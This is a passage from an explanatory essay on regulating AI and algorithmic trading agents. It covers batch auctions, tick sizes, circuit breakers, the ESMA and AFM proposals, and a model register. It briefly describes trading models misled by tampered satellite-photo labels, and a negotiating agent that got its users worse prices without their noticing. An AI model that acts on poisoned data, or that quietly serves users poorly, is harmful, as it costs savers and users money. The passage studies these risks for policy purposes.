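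Competition alone doesn't necessarily remove the profit from speed. The economist Eric Budish and two colleagues, who proposed frequent batch auctions, studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. From 2005 to 2011, the time a typical gap lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to seven, but the profit per trade barely changed.

Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds before it switched to continuous trading in 2020, so batching is practical. The main drawback is that traders have to wait for each batch, so they can't be sure of buying in one market at the moment they sell in another. Batches also do little when many agents make the same mistake. If hundreds of agents decide to sell over four minutes, one-second batches barely slow them down.

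The tick size, the smallest allowed price step, affects how cheaply one trader can get ahead of another. If a pension fund offers to buy at $10.00, a bot can get ahead by bidding $10.01 with a one-cent tick but must bid $10.05 with a five-cent tick. The larger tick discourages this but makes it harder to undercut market makers that charge too much. A US trial from 2016 to 2018 raised the tick to five cents for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies. More shares were available at the best prices, but small trades cost more.

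Circuit breakers pause trading during a sharp fall so that buyers have time to arrive. One helped end the 2010 flash crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a fake headline, however, the standard exchange pause never started, and freezing the agents' own orders worked better. Pauses also prevent people from selling when they may most want to, and traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it starts.

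### Testing agents and switching them off

European regulators have concentrated on the firms that run trading software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on 26 February, contains guidance for national regulators on applying existing rules. It followed a review of firms' safeguards prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding (ESMA announcement, 2026).

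It defines algorithmic trading broadly. If software chooses an order's price, timing or size, the rules apply to the investment firm even when a person approves the order. They don't apply if the software only suggests an investment and the person then trades without an algorithm.

ESMA expects firms to retest their software after any material change, and suggests that retraining a model counts as one. It also warns about small changes that add up. If each of 20 retrainings made a bot's typical order 5% larger, its orders would grow to about 2.7 times their original size, though no single change looked important.

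Firms must also set limits that traders can't override. ESMA wants limits on the total value of orders as well as on each order, because software often splits a large order into pieces. For example, 1,000 orders worth €20,000 each would pass a limit of €50,000 per order but add up to €20 million.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. If the algorithm relies on an outside language model, the firm can still switch it off, but proper testing may be difficult. If the model's developer changes the model without notice, the firm may not know that it needs to test the algorithm again.

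These rules mainly cover investment firms. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange is also responsible for the clients' algorithms, and solely responsible if the client isn't a regulated investment firm. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its list of high-risk uses, which officials review every year, doesn't include AI-based algorithmic trading.

The required stress tests check whether a firm's systems can handle twice their busiest trading volume of the past six months. Passing them doesn't show that the software will behave sensibly when many similar programs react at once. AFM proposes testing for this too. A firm can't run a realistic test alone because it doesn't know what its rivals' models will do, so a regulator would probably have to run a joint one.

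Testing is expensive, especially for small firms, and could leave the market to a few large ones. Emergency stops are also risky, because if many market makers switch off their programs at once, there will be fewer buyers just when the market needs them. In August 2007, losses grew when fast traders apparently pulled back.

The AFM also suggests making a named person or company responsible for every agent that can place orders. If one of these agents created another, the new agent would have the same regulatory status as the first. If agents began trading directly with each other outside the usual markets, their network might need a licence as a trading venue. These are proposals for debate in an exploratory study.

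### Could regulators reduce shared mistakes?

A trading firm generally can't tell how many others run the same model. Regulators could ask every firm which models and data its agents use. If 40% of the trading in a small company's shares depended on one model, regulators could then test, before a real crisis, how that model reacts to bad news. The AFM's proposals call for monitoring that can detect similar reactions across firms, but they don't include a register of models.

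A register would also have limits, because two firms may give the same model opposite instructions and two different models may react identically to a headline. Publishing it would help firms avoid models that many others use, but outsiders could also use it to learn whose mistakes are worth studying. Keeping it secret would prevent this and leave any decisions based on it to regulators.

Encouraging firms to use different models seems less effective than it sounds, because models from different families still share many errors. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, varying how often the agents made decisions helped more than mixing models, and it might be cheaper than making firms use a model they consider worse. But some agents would then react late to real news.

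Regulators could make the problem worse. AFM wants to supervise well-governed AI more lightly than opaque systems, which gives firms a good reason to choose trustworthy models. But if only a few models qualify, firms may all choose the same ones.

False data poses a different problem because it can mislead many models at once. The AFM thinks regulators may need to reinterpret the EU's phrase "any other behaviour" to cover it. For example, someone could tamper with the labels on satellite photos of car parks that trading models use to estimate a retailer's sales. This could move the retailer's share price even though the person hasn't placed an order or published a rumour. A broad interpretation would cover this, but people who publish faulty data in good faith might then worry about being accused of manipulation.

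### Should the law protect bot owners at all?

One view is that bot owners should protect themselves. Macey and Enriques argue that manipulation law protects the information in prices, which helps direct money to useful investments, and that neither it nor insider-trading law exists to make trading fair between traders. Someone who buys a share that bots have priced too low makes its price more informative, even though the bots' owners lose money.

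Losses also give owners a reason to fix their bots. Timber Hill changed its robot after the Oslo traders exploited it. It might have had less reason to do so if the law had guaranteed its money back. Some owners are unlikely to get much sympathy. The bots that lost $25 million to the Peraire-Bueno brothers made money by raising the prices other people paid. The bots belonged to three entities, and only one person came forward as an alleged victim, according to Pearl (2026), *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*.

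The opposite answer starts from the savers who bear the loss. If other traders detect a pension fund's trading program and raise the fund's average cost by five cents a share, an order for a million shares costs savers an extra $50,000. The savers didn't choose the program and can't fix it. AFM warns that large investors may respond by moving their trades to less transparent markets, which would leave less information in public prices. So even people who care only about accurate prices have some reason to worry about predictable funds.

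Banning traders from anticipating a fund's purchases would go too far, though. Regulators would struggle to tell this apart from ordinary forecasting, since a trader who buys early may simply have noticed that the share was cheap. It would be more practical to let large investors hide their orders better and to require brokers to test whether their trading programs are easy to detect.

People who use shopping or investment agents have a stronger claim to protection than trading firms. They usually can't inspect the model, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, those with the weaker agent didn't notice that it had got them worse prices. AFM suggests standard warnings when general-purpose AI gives investment advice. Independent tests of competing agents could show users how much a particular agent loses in negotiations, which a warning wouldn't.
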